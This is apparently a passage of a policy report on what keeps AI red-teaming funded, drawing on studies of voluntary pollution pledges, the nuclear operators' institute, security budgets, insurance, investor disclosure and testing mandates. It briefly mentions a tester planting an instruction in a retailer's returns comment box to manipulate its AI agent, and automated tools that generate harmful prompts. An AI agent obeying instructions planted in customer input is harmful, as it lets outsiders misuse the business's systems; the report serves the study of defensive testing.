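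Pollution pledges are easier to study. Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have signed a pledge. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers can track releases from signatories and similar non-signatories for years, starting before the pledge.

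### Comparing members with non-members

If the members of a voluntary scheme cut their pollution by 30% over five years while other companies cut theirs by 20%, the scheme may have caused the difference. But if the members joined because they had already ordered cleaner machinery, they would have cut pollution by 30% anyway, and the scheme achieved nothing. The comparison can also make a scheme look worse than it is. If the companies with the oldest plants joined, and would have managed only a 15% cut on their own, the scheme's real effect was 15 percentage points, not 10. Researchers call this the self-selection problem, because companies choose whether to join and their reasons may also affect their results. The same problem makes the high scores of Frontier Model Forum members on the White House commitments hard to interpret.

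The simplest remedy is to compare factories of the same size that make the same products. This removes differences recorded in the data, but not hidden ones, such as a chief executive who cares about pollution. If a company joins partway through the period, researchers can also compare it with its own earlier record, which cancels out anything about the company that stays constant.

A more ambitious method is to look for something that pushed some companies to join the scheme but did not otherwise affect pollution at the factory under study. Economists call this an instrumental variable. It works a little like a lottery for membership if the push has no other effect on pollution, which is hard to prove.

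### Responsible Care

During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The scheme's codes contained more than 100 management practices and called for companies to keep reducing their waste and releases, but didn't specify by how much. Chief executives signed their companies' self-assessments. A board member described the association's treatment of slow companies as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

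In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's weighted total with the total expected for a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

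The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and specialised in chemicals. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. Such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. As described earlier, dirtier companies were also more likely to join. This was true both when companies were compared within a branch of the industry and when branches were compared with each other.

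After 1990, members reduced their pollution more slowly than similar non-members. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own earlier records, however, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. That comparison used little data, because it depended on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had joined at the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the scheme had slowed its members' progress, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

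The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members of Responsible Care and hardly changed among members. This may be because the scheme turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison understates the scheme's effect, because the scheme caused some of the non-members' improvement.

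King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They suggested sanctions may have to come from informed outsiders, such as a regulator or an independent certifier.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox for not fully dealing with self-selection and for estimating the size of factories in some years from a figure that factories often report wrongly. A factory whose output had fallen by 20% might report its output relative to the previous year as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the number of employees each year instead.

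The study dealt with self-selection by looking at each company's other factories. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs it less, because it has to do that work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. If the Louisiana plant becomes cleaner than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure, the scheme is probably the reason. The method assumes that Dow doesn't bring cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the scheme would look more effective than it was, so this weakness can't explain a finding that the scheme didn't work.

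An early version of the research, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership in the scheme did not reduce pollution per employee, and some calculations showed a 7–9% rise in air pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with a similar plant outside the scheme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of cuts.

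The 16% is only as reliable as the adjustments for self-selection and other differences, which reversed the result of a simple comparison. Before those adjustments, the early version's data showed that members cut their air pollution per employee by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members.

Members may have used the scheme to avoid scrutiny, since regulators and campaigners watch a member less closely when they trust it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn against relying on schemes that, like this one before 2002, neither require outside certification nor penalise poor performance. Their data end in 2001, so they can't show whether certification helped. The lack of certification is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it directly, because they compared members with non-members rather than certified companies with uncertified ones.

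### Two answers about the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary scheme of its own. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and the 1,294 that joined had produced about 59% of the releases in 1990. The EPA offered technical help and public recognition, but did not penalise companies for missing a target or dropping out.

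The country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and companies outside it were reducing their releases too. The Toxics Release Inventory had also recently made companies' releases public, and embarrassment may have led some to cut them without any pledge.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all made a commitment to the EPA. They compared the 126 factories that had also made their own commitment with the 1,908 that had not. They concluded that the factories' own commitments had not reduced releases.

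This is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. In two of their three main calculations, the committed factories' releases were a little over 40% lower, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no reduction. The third showed a statistically significant cut. With only 126 committed factories, the study could easily have missed a real effect. However, Vidovic and Khanna also found no significant effect in a larger sample of 8,583 factories, 792 of which had made a commitment.

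Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, compared companies and estimated that joining the voluntary programme cut participants' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level.

Innes and Sam also estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections at a company's factories by 26% or 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%, even though the EPA had said that participants would receive no relief from normal enforcement. Companies that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Selling directly to consumers made no clear difference to whether a company joined, which is evidence against the idea that companies joined to please environmentally minded customers.

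| | Vidovic and Khanna | Innes and Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Factories with and without their own commitment, all owned by participating companies | Companies that joined and companies that did not |
| Main sample | 2,034 factories | 319 companies |
| Fall in releases, 1991–95, before adjustments | 46% with a commitment, 43% without | 50% for participants, 34% for others |
| Estimated effect | Not significant in most calculations | Over 45% of participants' 1990 emissions |

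Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Suppose a company joins and orders all eight of its factories to use less benzene, and two of the eight also write to the EPA. Innes and Sam would count the cuts at all eight factories as an effect of joining. Vidovic and Khanna would compare the two factories with the other six, see the same cuts in both groups, and find no effect.

Vidovic and Khanna wanted to know what effect promises have without a reward or a punishment, so they deliberately based their comparison on factories' own commitments. A company could gain good publicity by joining, but a factory gained little from its own commitment because the whole company shared the credit. Innes and Sam studied a promise that seems to have brought fewer inspections, so the two results could both be right.

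That doesn't settle the whole dispute, because researchers who compare companies also disagree. In an earlier study, Vidovic and Khanna found that the effect on companies disappeared once they allowed for the general decline in releases. The result depends on which companies are compared, even before any adjustment. Among 368 listed companies in their 2011 data, participants cut their releases by 42.4% and non-participants by 43.6%. Among all the companies in the EPA's records, participants cut theirs by 41.8% and non-participants by 30.4%.

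Innes and Sam found that between 70% and 85% of the programme's effect came in 1992, its first full year. Such large, quick cuts suggest that some companies had planned them before joining, which is another reason for caution. Innes and Sam corrected statistically for self-selection, but no correction is guaranteed to remove every such case.

### When companies keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested the conditions under which industrial facilities that promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance with the law. They studied a sample of American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

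Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

Inspection and threats therefore had different effects. A manager who promises to improve under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, and the promise alone may achieve that. A manager who volunteers without being threatened is more likely to believe in the work. Close inspection can then assure that manager that competitors aren't saving money by doing less. That worry made both developers shorten their tests in the earlier game.

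This evidence complicates the theory that companies volunteer to prevent a law. A bill that looks likely to pass may lead companies to make more promises but keep a smaller share of them. Companies made the AI pledges of autumn 2026 while Congress was considering several bills, so the evidence gives more reason to doubt those pledges than to doubt Microsoft's decision to set up a red team in 2018, when no such bill was pending.

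Regulators don't inspect facilities at random, so some of these differences may come from the facilities themselves. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. Their finding about poor compliers also suggests that self-regulation is least effective at the facilities where it could help most.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

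INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect plants. It grades each plant and shares the grades within the industry but not with the public. The operators helped write the standards and gave INPO the authority to press individual members for change. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, explains that they did so because they recognised that one operator's actions affect all the others.

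The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also ties nuclear operators together financially. It requires all of them to contribute to compensation if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants insurers of one another. He also says it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that did not belong to INPO, which, if true, makes membership voluntary only in theory.

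INPO can also turn to the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and later called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

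INPO has lasted. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, 47 years after the accident, includes a section by INPO on the industry's safety work. It is harder to show how much safer INPO has made the plants, because every operator belongs and there are no similar non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade association, describes 20 years of steady improvement. It credits INPO, but also the operators' own safety culture, a strong regulator and that regulator's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

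Even INPO's admirers have seldom proposed it as a substitute for law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### What AI companies could copy

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the most capable models, their engineers understand one another's work, and a serious accident at one would probably damage them all. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could send experienced red-teamers into each member and grade its testing. It could also share the grades among the members' chief executives, which would give each of them a reason to avoid the lowest grade.

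Competition would make peer inspection harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear operators. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so one could show another company's staff around its plant without much fear of losing customers. If OpenAI opened an unreleased model to Google engineers, it would be showing its next product to a rival. Inspectors employed by the authority itself could reduce that problem, but every week they spent on a model would still delay its launch.

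AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so one developer doesn't have to help pay for another's accident. An American AI standards body would have no regulator like the NRC to call on either. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market, but it used export controls, not a power to punish weak testing. Europe's AI Office is closer to the NRC, since it can evaluate a model itself and require corrective measures.

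The chemical studies also depended on a measure that every company had to report, and AI has no equivalent. Researchers can compare the pounds of benzene that different factories release. Red-teaming is harder to compare, because two teams that each spend three weeks on a model may do very different work, and the number of faults they find is a poor guide to the quality of that work. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, even though they were asking only about pollution.

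An AI scheme that required only a red team, a budget and a written report would have the same weakness as Responsible Care's codes, which set no emissions targets. An outside body could measure the quality of testing by planting known faults in a copy of a system and counting how many the company's testers find. Suppose the retailer's five testers found nine of ten planted faults, and the one who remained after the cuts found four. Testing would clearly have got worse, even if the number of real faults had also fallen. The score would cover only the kinds of fault the outside body planted, and it would have to keep changing them so that testers couldn't prepare for them.

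## What keeps a programme funded inside an organisation

If the retailer's last tester finds only four of ten planted faults, she has a good argument for more staff, though she still has to persuade someone who could spend the money on something else. Researchers have barely studied how companies decide whether to fund AI red teams, but they have asked security executives how they get funding for older kinds of security work.

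### How security chiefs get their budgets

Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Most were heads of security at large organisations in healthcare, finance, retail and government, and 31 of the 40 worked in the United States. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants, so the sample may lean towards companies that already took security seriously. The researchers called their findings exploratory.

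The executives ranked their top three reasons for spending on security. They chose reducing perceived risk and complying with rules far more often than anything else. Only a few chose customers' requirements, and one chose saving money. Several said pointing to a legal or contractual obligation was the most reliable way to get a project funded.

This supports the case for a mandate, but the interviews also suggest that the case has a limit. Three of the four executives who said senior management did not support their work relied mainly on compliance arguments to win more money. One of the more successful executives used compliance as his last argument, because he thought too many programmes aimed for the minimum that would earn "a check mark".

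When deciding which threats to spend on, the executives relied mostly on industry best practice and formal frameworks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Past attacks on their own company came third. Calculations of financial return came fourth, and most of those who chose them ranked them third. Very few executives put a number on the return. One avoided telling his board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" because he doubted the argument would persuade anyone. The Gordon–Loeb model therefore describes what a company should spend better than it describes how companies decide what to spend.

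In one exception, a security chief at a financial company had spent nine months running code reviews to test software, and concluded that finding faults early was saving the company $1–2 million. He said it was the first such calculation he had seen that could convince the business side.

Copying peers came last on the executives' list, although best practice partly reflects what peers do. While 46% of the executives thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, only 7% thought the same of their peers, and 64% thought their peers spent too little.

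About 88% of the executives said their budgets had grown, and most attributed the growth to recent breaches in the news, especially one at the health insurer Anthem. Managers who resisted a request often doubted that the security team could hire enough people to spend the money well. Five executives lacked adequate support because their companies had not had recent security problems and saw no reason to do more than regulators required.

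More recent work suggests that commercial motives have become stronger. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey of 1,083 managers in Europe, Britain and the United States, found that managers increasingly see security as a competitive advantage. It also found limited resources, a shortage of skilled people and resistance within companies. Managers who believe that security wins business may still fund a new product instead.

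The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that the share of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically before deploying them, 24% did so once, and about a third had no process. The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. According to AB magazine, the sample was 804 executives, academics and officials in 92 countries.

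These figures show that many more organisations check an AI tool before they use it, but not that they red-team it. A retailer could count itself among the 64% after reading its supplier's security documents. Organisations can also cut funding while the danger is growing. In the same survey, 12% of North American organisations said they had cut their security budgets because of geopolitical volatility.

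### One contract can pay for a red team

Suppose an AI company's red team costs $2.5 million a year. A bank pays the company $40 million a year to use its model, of which $28 million is profit. The bank now wants proof of adversarial testing, and the sales department thinks there is a 10% chance of losing the contract without it. The expected loss is $2.8 million a year, which is more than the team costs, so this one requirement justifies funding the team even if it never prevents a failure.

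The team's advantage in this example is small. The team breaks even when the chance of losing the bank is about 9%, and a sales department can't estimate the chance that precisely.

| What changes | Expected profit protected | Compared with the team's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.8 million | $0.3 million more |
| The chance of losing the bank is 5% | $1.4 million | $1.1 million less |
| Testing cuts the chance from 10% to 3%, not to zero | $1.96 million | $0.54 million less |
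| A second bank of the same size wants the same proof | $5.6 million | $3.1 million more |

The last row favours large developers, because they can show the same test report to many customers. A small company with one nervous customer has to recover the full cost of testing from that customer.

The bank's standard of proof matters even more. If a $400,000 test by an outside firm would satisfy the bank, the company could close its own team, save $2.1 million and keep the contract. To protect the team's time and range of work, the bank would have to specify how long the testers need, what they must try to break and what happens to their findings.

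Some people who advise buyers have begun to expect evidence of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* direct auditors to look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. Schmidt and Xu (2026), in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, argue that GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming tool that a developer built for internal use, sets a new baseline for companies that sell AI. They work for Gartner, a research company whose reports 82% of the executives interviewed by Moore and colleagues used when choosing security products. Neither document shows how often customers have refused to buy an untested system.

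Governments can use a standard clause to set conditions in many contracts at once. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, drafted one for AI in early 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *AI for Government* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the clause would set performance standards and override sellers' terms. A revised version in June, still a proposal, concentrated on protecting data in language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it would also give a supplier notice and a chance to correct a breach before the government ended the contract for cause. A similar clause could require red-teaming, and a supplier that cut its testers would then risk losing federal sales.

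Large buyers do not always reward caution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about permitted uses, not testing, but Anthropic lost business for keeping a restriction. Anthropic has warned investors that other customers may now delay purchases or want extra protection in their contracts.

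### Insurers and AI certification

An insurer can support testing by charging less for a well-tested system or by refusing to cover an untested one. Many American insurers are instead preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, which remove cover for various injuries and damage. More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but nobody will know how widely they are used until customers renew their policies.

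PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that states approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government policy to help a proper AI insurance market develop.

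An exclusion has two opposite effects on a testing budget. If the retailer's policy no longer covers injuries its agent causes, the retailer has to pay for them itself, which gives it more reason to look for faults. But the insurer then has no reason to ask how the retailer tested the agent. The finance department no longer has to answer those questions every year, so the security chief loses a source of outside support for the budget.

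*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good AI risk management a condition of full cover. In a survey of businesses by the insurance broker Gallagher, which has a commercial interest in the subject, 36% of respondents expected insurers to adapt their renewal questionnaires to AI and 31% expected them to look for robust AI governance at renewal, while 35% expected exclusions (Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*). These are predictions about insurers, and a questionnaire leads organisations to fund testing only if a bad answer raises their premium.

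A few start-ups already link insurance to testing. One is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents against a standard called AIUC-1. Trout, who works there, lists Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among its competitors. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, and that the AIUC-1 certificate made it possible to insure them. One of ElevenLabs' customers had an agent certified in four weeks.

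This is the clearest example of testing leading directly to insurance cover, but it comes from the company's own publicity, which doesn't give the policy's price or payout limit. AIUC also earns money from companies that want its certificate, so it has a reason not to make the standard too hard. Insurers have a reason to resist a weak standard because they have to pay the claims. If certificates expire and renewal requires new tests, testing becomes a regular expense instead of a one-time purchase.

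Insurance suits the risks of voice agents better than the largest risks of frontier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. An insurer that caps its payout at $50 million has little reason to pay for tests meant to help prevent a disaster that would cost billions.

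### What shareholders want to know

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, devotes about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks. In it, the company admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list of risks is poor evidence of thorough testing. Disclosure can still help a red team, because a publicly traded company that misleads investors about something important can face legal claims. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to ask whether the testing it describes actually takes place. This makes it legally riskier to run a programme in name only, provided the company has described the programme in enough detail for someone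 to prove the description false.

Investors may also see caution as a cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to look for information about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit Anthropic's earnings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company itself listed its safety stance as a risk, warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

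In early September, before the share sale, Anthropic also advertised that its new models' safeguards would interrupt users less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic expected customers to like the change, whether it came from weaker protection or from better testing that let the company stop blocking harmless questions.

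The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company would pay for safety (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also expects the founders to keep control through a special class of shares. If so, outside shareholders would find it hard to cut Anthropic's red team, or to save it if the founders lost interest.

### Staff who might resign or speak out

Skilled testers are hard to replace, which gives them some influence over their employer. One security chief told Moore and colleagues that he had lost a candidate to an offer $30,000 higher, and another had kept three jobs open for months. AI companies now pay far more. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. A company that drives out experienced testers has to pay to recruit replacements and wait while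 they learn how its systems fail.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

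Within two weeks OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board. That month the news site Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and OpenAI then released former staff from those agreements. Public criticism therefore led to a new committee and more freedom for employees to speak, but it did not bring back the team or its computing power. Superalignment did research, not red-teaming, so the case is about safety budgets in general.

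Staff can also use their influence for other purposes. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned. Many also held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Mass staff pressure protects a red team only if the staff care more about testing than about the next launch.

Testers who resign one at a time may weaken the programme they want to defend. The people most worried about a cut are often the first to resign, and their manager can leave the posts empty without announcing a cut.

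### How long an incident helps

After an incident, management listens to testers it might otherwise ignore. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how company boards oversee security, found that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?", or respond to an incident in the news by asking "Could that happen to us?" A security chief who already has a plan when the board asks has a good chance of getting it funded. Moore and colleagues report that after a serious breach at one large retailer, management was willing to spend heavily but hired a new security chief to decide where.

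Nobody appears to have measured how quickly this willingness fades for AI testing, but the economist Justin Gallagher studied a similar question about American flood insurance in a 2014 paper. The number of people who bought policies jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years, even though the risk of a flood had not fallen. A company's willingness might fade sooner, because the executives who lived through an incident often change jobs before then.

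Attention to wider threats also declines. In the World Economic Forum surveys, the share of organisations changing their security strategy because of geopolitics fell from 93% in 2023 to 66% in 2026, though some may have already made the changes they needed.

A red team can make support last longer by using it to secure things that are hard to reverse. If the retailer suffers a weekend of refund fraud, its security chief would do better to ask for permanent posts and a rule that every new payment power be tested before it goes live, rather than a one-year budget increase. Ten years later, a manager who had never heard of the fraud would still have to abolish the rule openly to stop the testing.

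### Who hears the findings and who can act on them

A red team's budget depends partly on whether its findings hurt the manager it reports to. If that manager is the head of the product, every serious finding threatens their launch date. Financial companies have dealt with a similar conflict in computer security. In the 2015 interviews, none of their security chiefs reported to the head of information technology, although most of those in retail and government did. One chief argued that security exists to manage risk and doesn't belong in a technology department. Others preferred to stay in one, and a team close to the engineers may find it easier to get problems fixed.

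This conflict costs much more when the red team can delay a release. Suppose a new product should earn $1.5 million a week in profit, and the red team holds it back for two weeks. If the company never recovers those sales, the delay costs $3 million, more than the team's annual budget of $2.5 million. The loss appears in the sales department's results, so the head of sales has a strong reason to want a smaller or weaker red team.

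A team without the power to delay a launch makes fewer enemies, but it may look useless. If executives regularly release products before reading its reports, they can reasonably ask what they are paying for. A team's funding is safer if a senior person who doesn't depend on the launch decides whether to delay it. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2024, when it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay a release. The company has not published how often the committee uses that power.

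Even when an employer listens to its red team, it may not fix what the team finds. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, reported in 2025 that its customers had fixed 69% of serious findings overall but only 21% of those in applications built on language models. Cobalt benefits from making security look neglected, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. Part of the gap is also outside customers' control, because a business that rents a model can't retrain it and may have to wait for the developer to fix the problem.

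Low repair rates weaken the next budget request. A finance director who sees that the company fixed only one in five serious faults may pay for fewer tests, when it would be better to pay for more engineers. Some of the companies that Moore and colleagues studied had deliberately made a similar choice, going without software for detecting data leaks because they didn't have enough people to act on its warnings.

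Publishing results inside the organisation can help. One security chief described a colleague who graded each division on 20 measures, such as how quickly it installed software fixes, and showed the grades to executives. The divisions began to compete for better grades. A red team could similarly show executives how many serious findings each product team has left open for more than a month.

### Cheaper attacks and fewer experts

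Software now does much of the repetitive work in red-teaming. Microsoft released PyRIT, a free tool for this, in February 2024. The company said it had used PyRIT to generate several thousand harmful prompts for one of its Copilot products and score the answers within hours instead of weeks.

Automation makes a programme's budget easier to defend. If it cut the cost of the red team in the earlier example from $2.5 million to $1 million, the bank's contract would justify the team even if the chance of losing that contract were only 3.6%. Smaller companies that can't afford a standing team may be able to pay for a few days of automated attacks.

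The saving becomes a risk if a manager keeps the software and dismisses the people who know what to look for. The AIUC-1 tests use scenarios based on documented AI failures. They can show whether an agent repeats known mistakes, but someone has to discover a mistake before it can be added to the tests. At the retailer, a tester who understood returns thought of writing an instruction in the comment box. Software could then have tried the trick in ten thousand wordings. Microsoft's 2025 paper on attacking its own products argued that people were still needed for specialist subjects, other languages and cultures, and judging how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

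The World Economic Forum also warned that relying too much on automation can create blind spots. But the most capable models have improved a great deal since Microsoft wrote its paper, and can now invent attacks as well as repeat them. A manager could use the planted faults described earlier to measure how much the experts still add, by comparing what the software catches alone with what it and the experts catch together.

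### Teams that closed and teams that lasted

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer reported that the ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive had told staff that senior leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it was spending more on responsible AI work overall.

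Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, survived. One plausible reason is that it gave engineers specific faults to fix, while the ethics team gave advice whose effect was harder to show. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and the two teams differed in other ways.

New owners can quickly end a programme, even one with a record of finding faults. In 2021, a Twitter team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff the following week, including nearly all of that team. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

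Established red teams can also lose people. In early 2025 the US government's cost-cutting campaign ended contracts at the cybersecurity agency CISA, and two of the people affected told TechCrunch that more than 100 workers had lost their jobs, including members of its red teams. CISA replied that it had cut duplicated work and that its red team was still operating, which is compatible with the workers' account.

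OpenAI's preparedness team has lasted since October 2023 despite changes of leadership, while its Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The preparedness team produces assessments that OpenAI uses to decide on safeguards and publishes with its models, so launches would be harder without the team. Since August 2025, the European duty to test has given OpenAI another reason to keep it.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fortune reported in September 2025 that it had about 15 members and belonged to the company's policy division, under the co-founder Jack Clark. The team therefore has a sponsor who doesn't run the products it tests. But its budget may also depend on how much Anthropic values influence in Washington, because its findings help the company explain AI risks to governments as well as decide on its own safeguards.

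## What a legal duty adds to testing and what it can damage

A red team that relies on one sponsor or one contract can lose its money in a single budget round. A legal duty gives it more security, because the company has to keep testing after the sponsor leaves and the contract ends. Whether the testing is any good depends on what the law contains. It can add four things:

- a minimum, which matters most for companies that would otherwise do nothing
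- a penalty for doing less
- testers whose income doesn't depend on pleasing the company
- disclosure of the results to a regulator or the public

Voluntary arrangements already supply some of these.

| Arrangement | Minimum | Penalty | Independent testers | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety framework | Whatever the developer chooses | None | Sometimes | Usually a published summary |
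| Testing by government institutes | None | None | Yes, on the developer's timetable | Partial |
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety processes, but no set testing time | None in its entry rules | None required | Members publish guidelines |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an auditor | None | Promised but not defined | To a board committee |

No arrangement imposes a penalty or guarantees testers a set number of days. California has partly made up for the missing penalty by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A law could also guarantee testing time directly. One proposal that NTIA collected in 2024 would set a minimum period for evaluating a frontier model before release, including a minimum time for outside evaluators.

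### How a rule can narrow the work

Regulators find it hard to set a numerical standard for a chatbot because its answers vary with small changes in the question. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an alternative in which the government lists the most dangerous outcomes and independent testers look for those. A list stops a company from quietly dropping its tests for biological weapons, but testers may then look only for the outcomes on it.

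China's basic safety requirements for generative AI, issued in 2024, show how detailed a list can become. They list 31 risks and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Developers have to update the questions every month, which keeps the test current, but a company could still pass without anyone having a forty-message argument with the model like the one the retailer's testers had.

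The retailer had five testers for three weeks, or 15 person-weeks. Suppose a rule required tests for offensive language, leaked addresses and false advertising, and these took 12 person-weeks, including paperwork. That would leave three person-weeks for testers to try their own ideas, such as writing an instruction in the returns form. A retailer that had never tested anything would go from zero to 12 person-weeks under the same rule.

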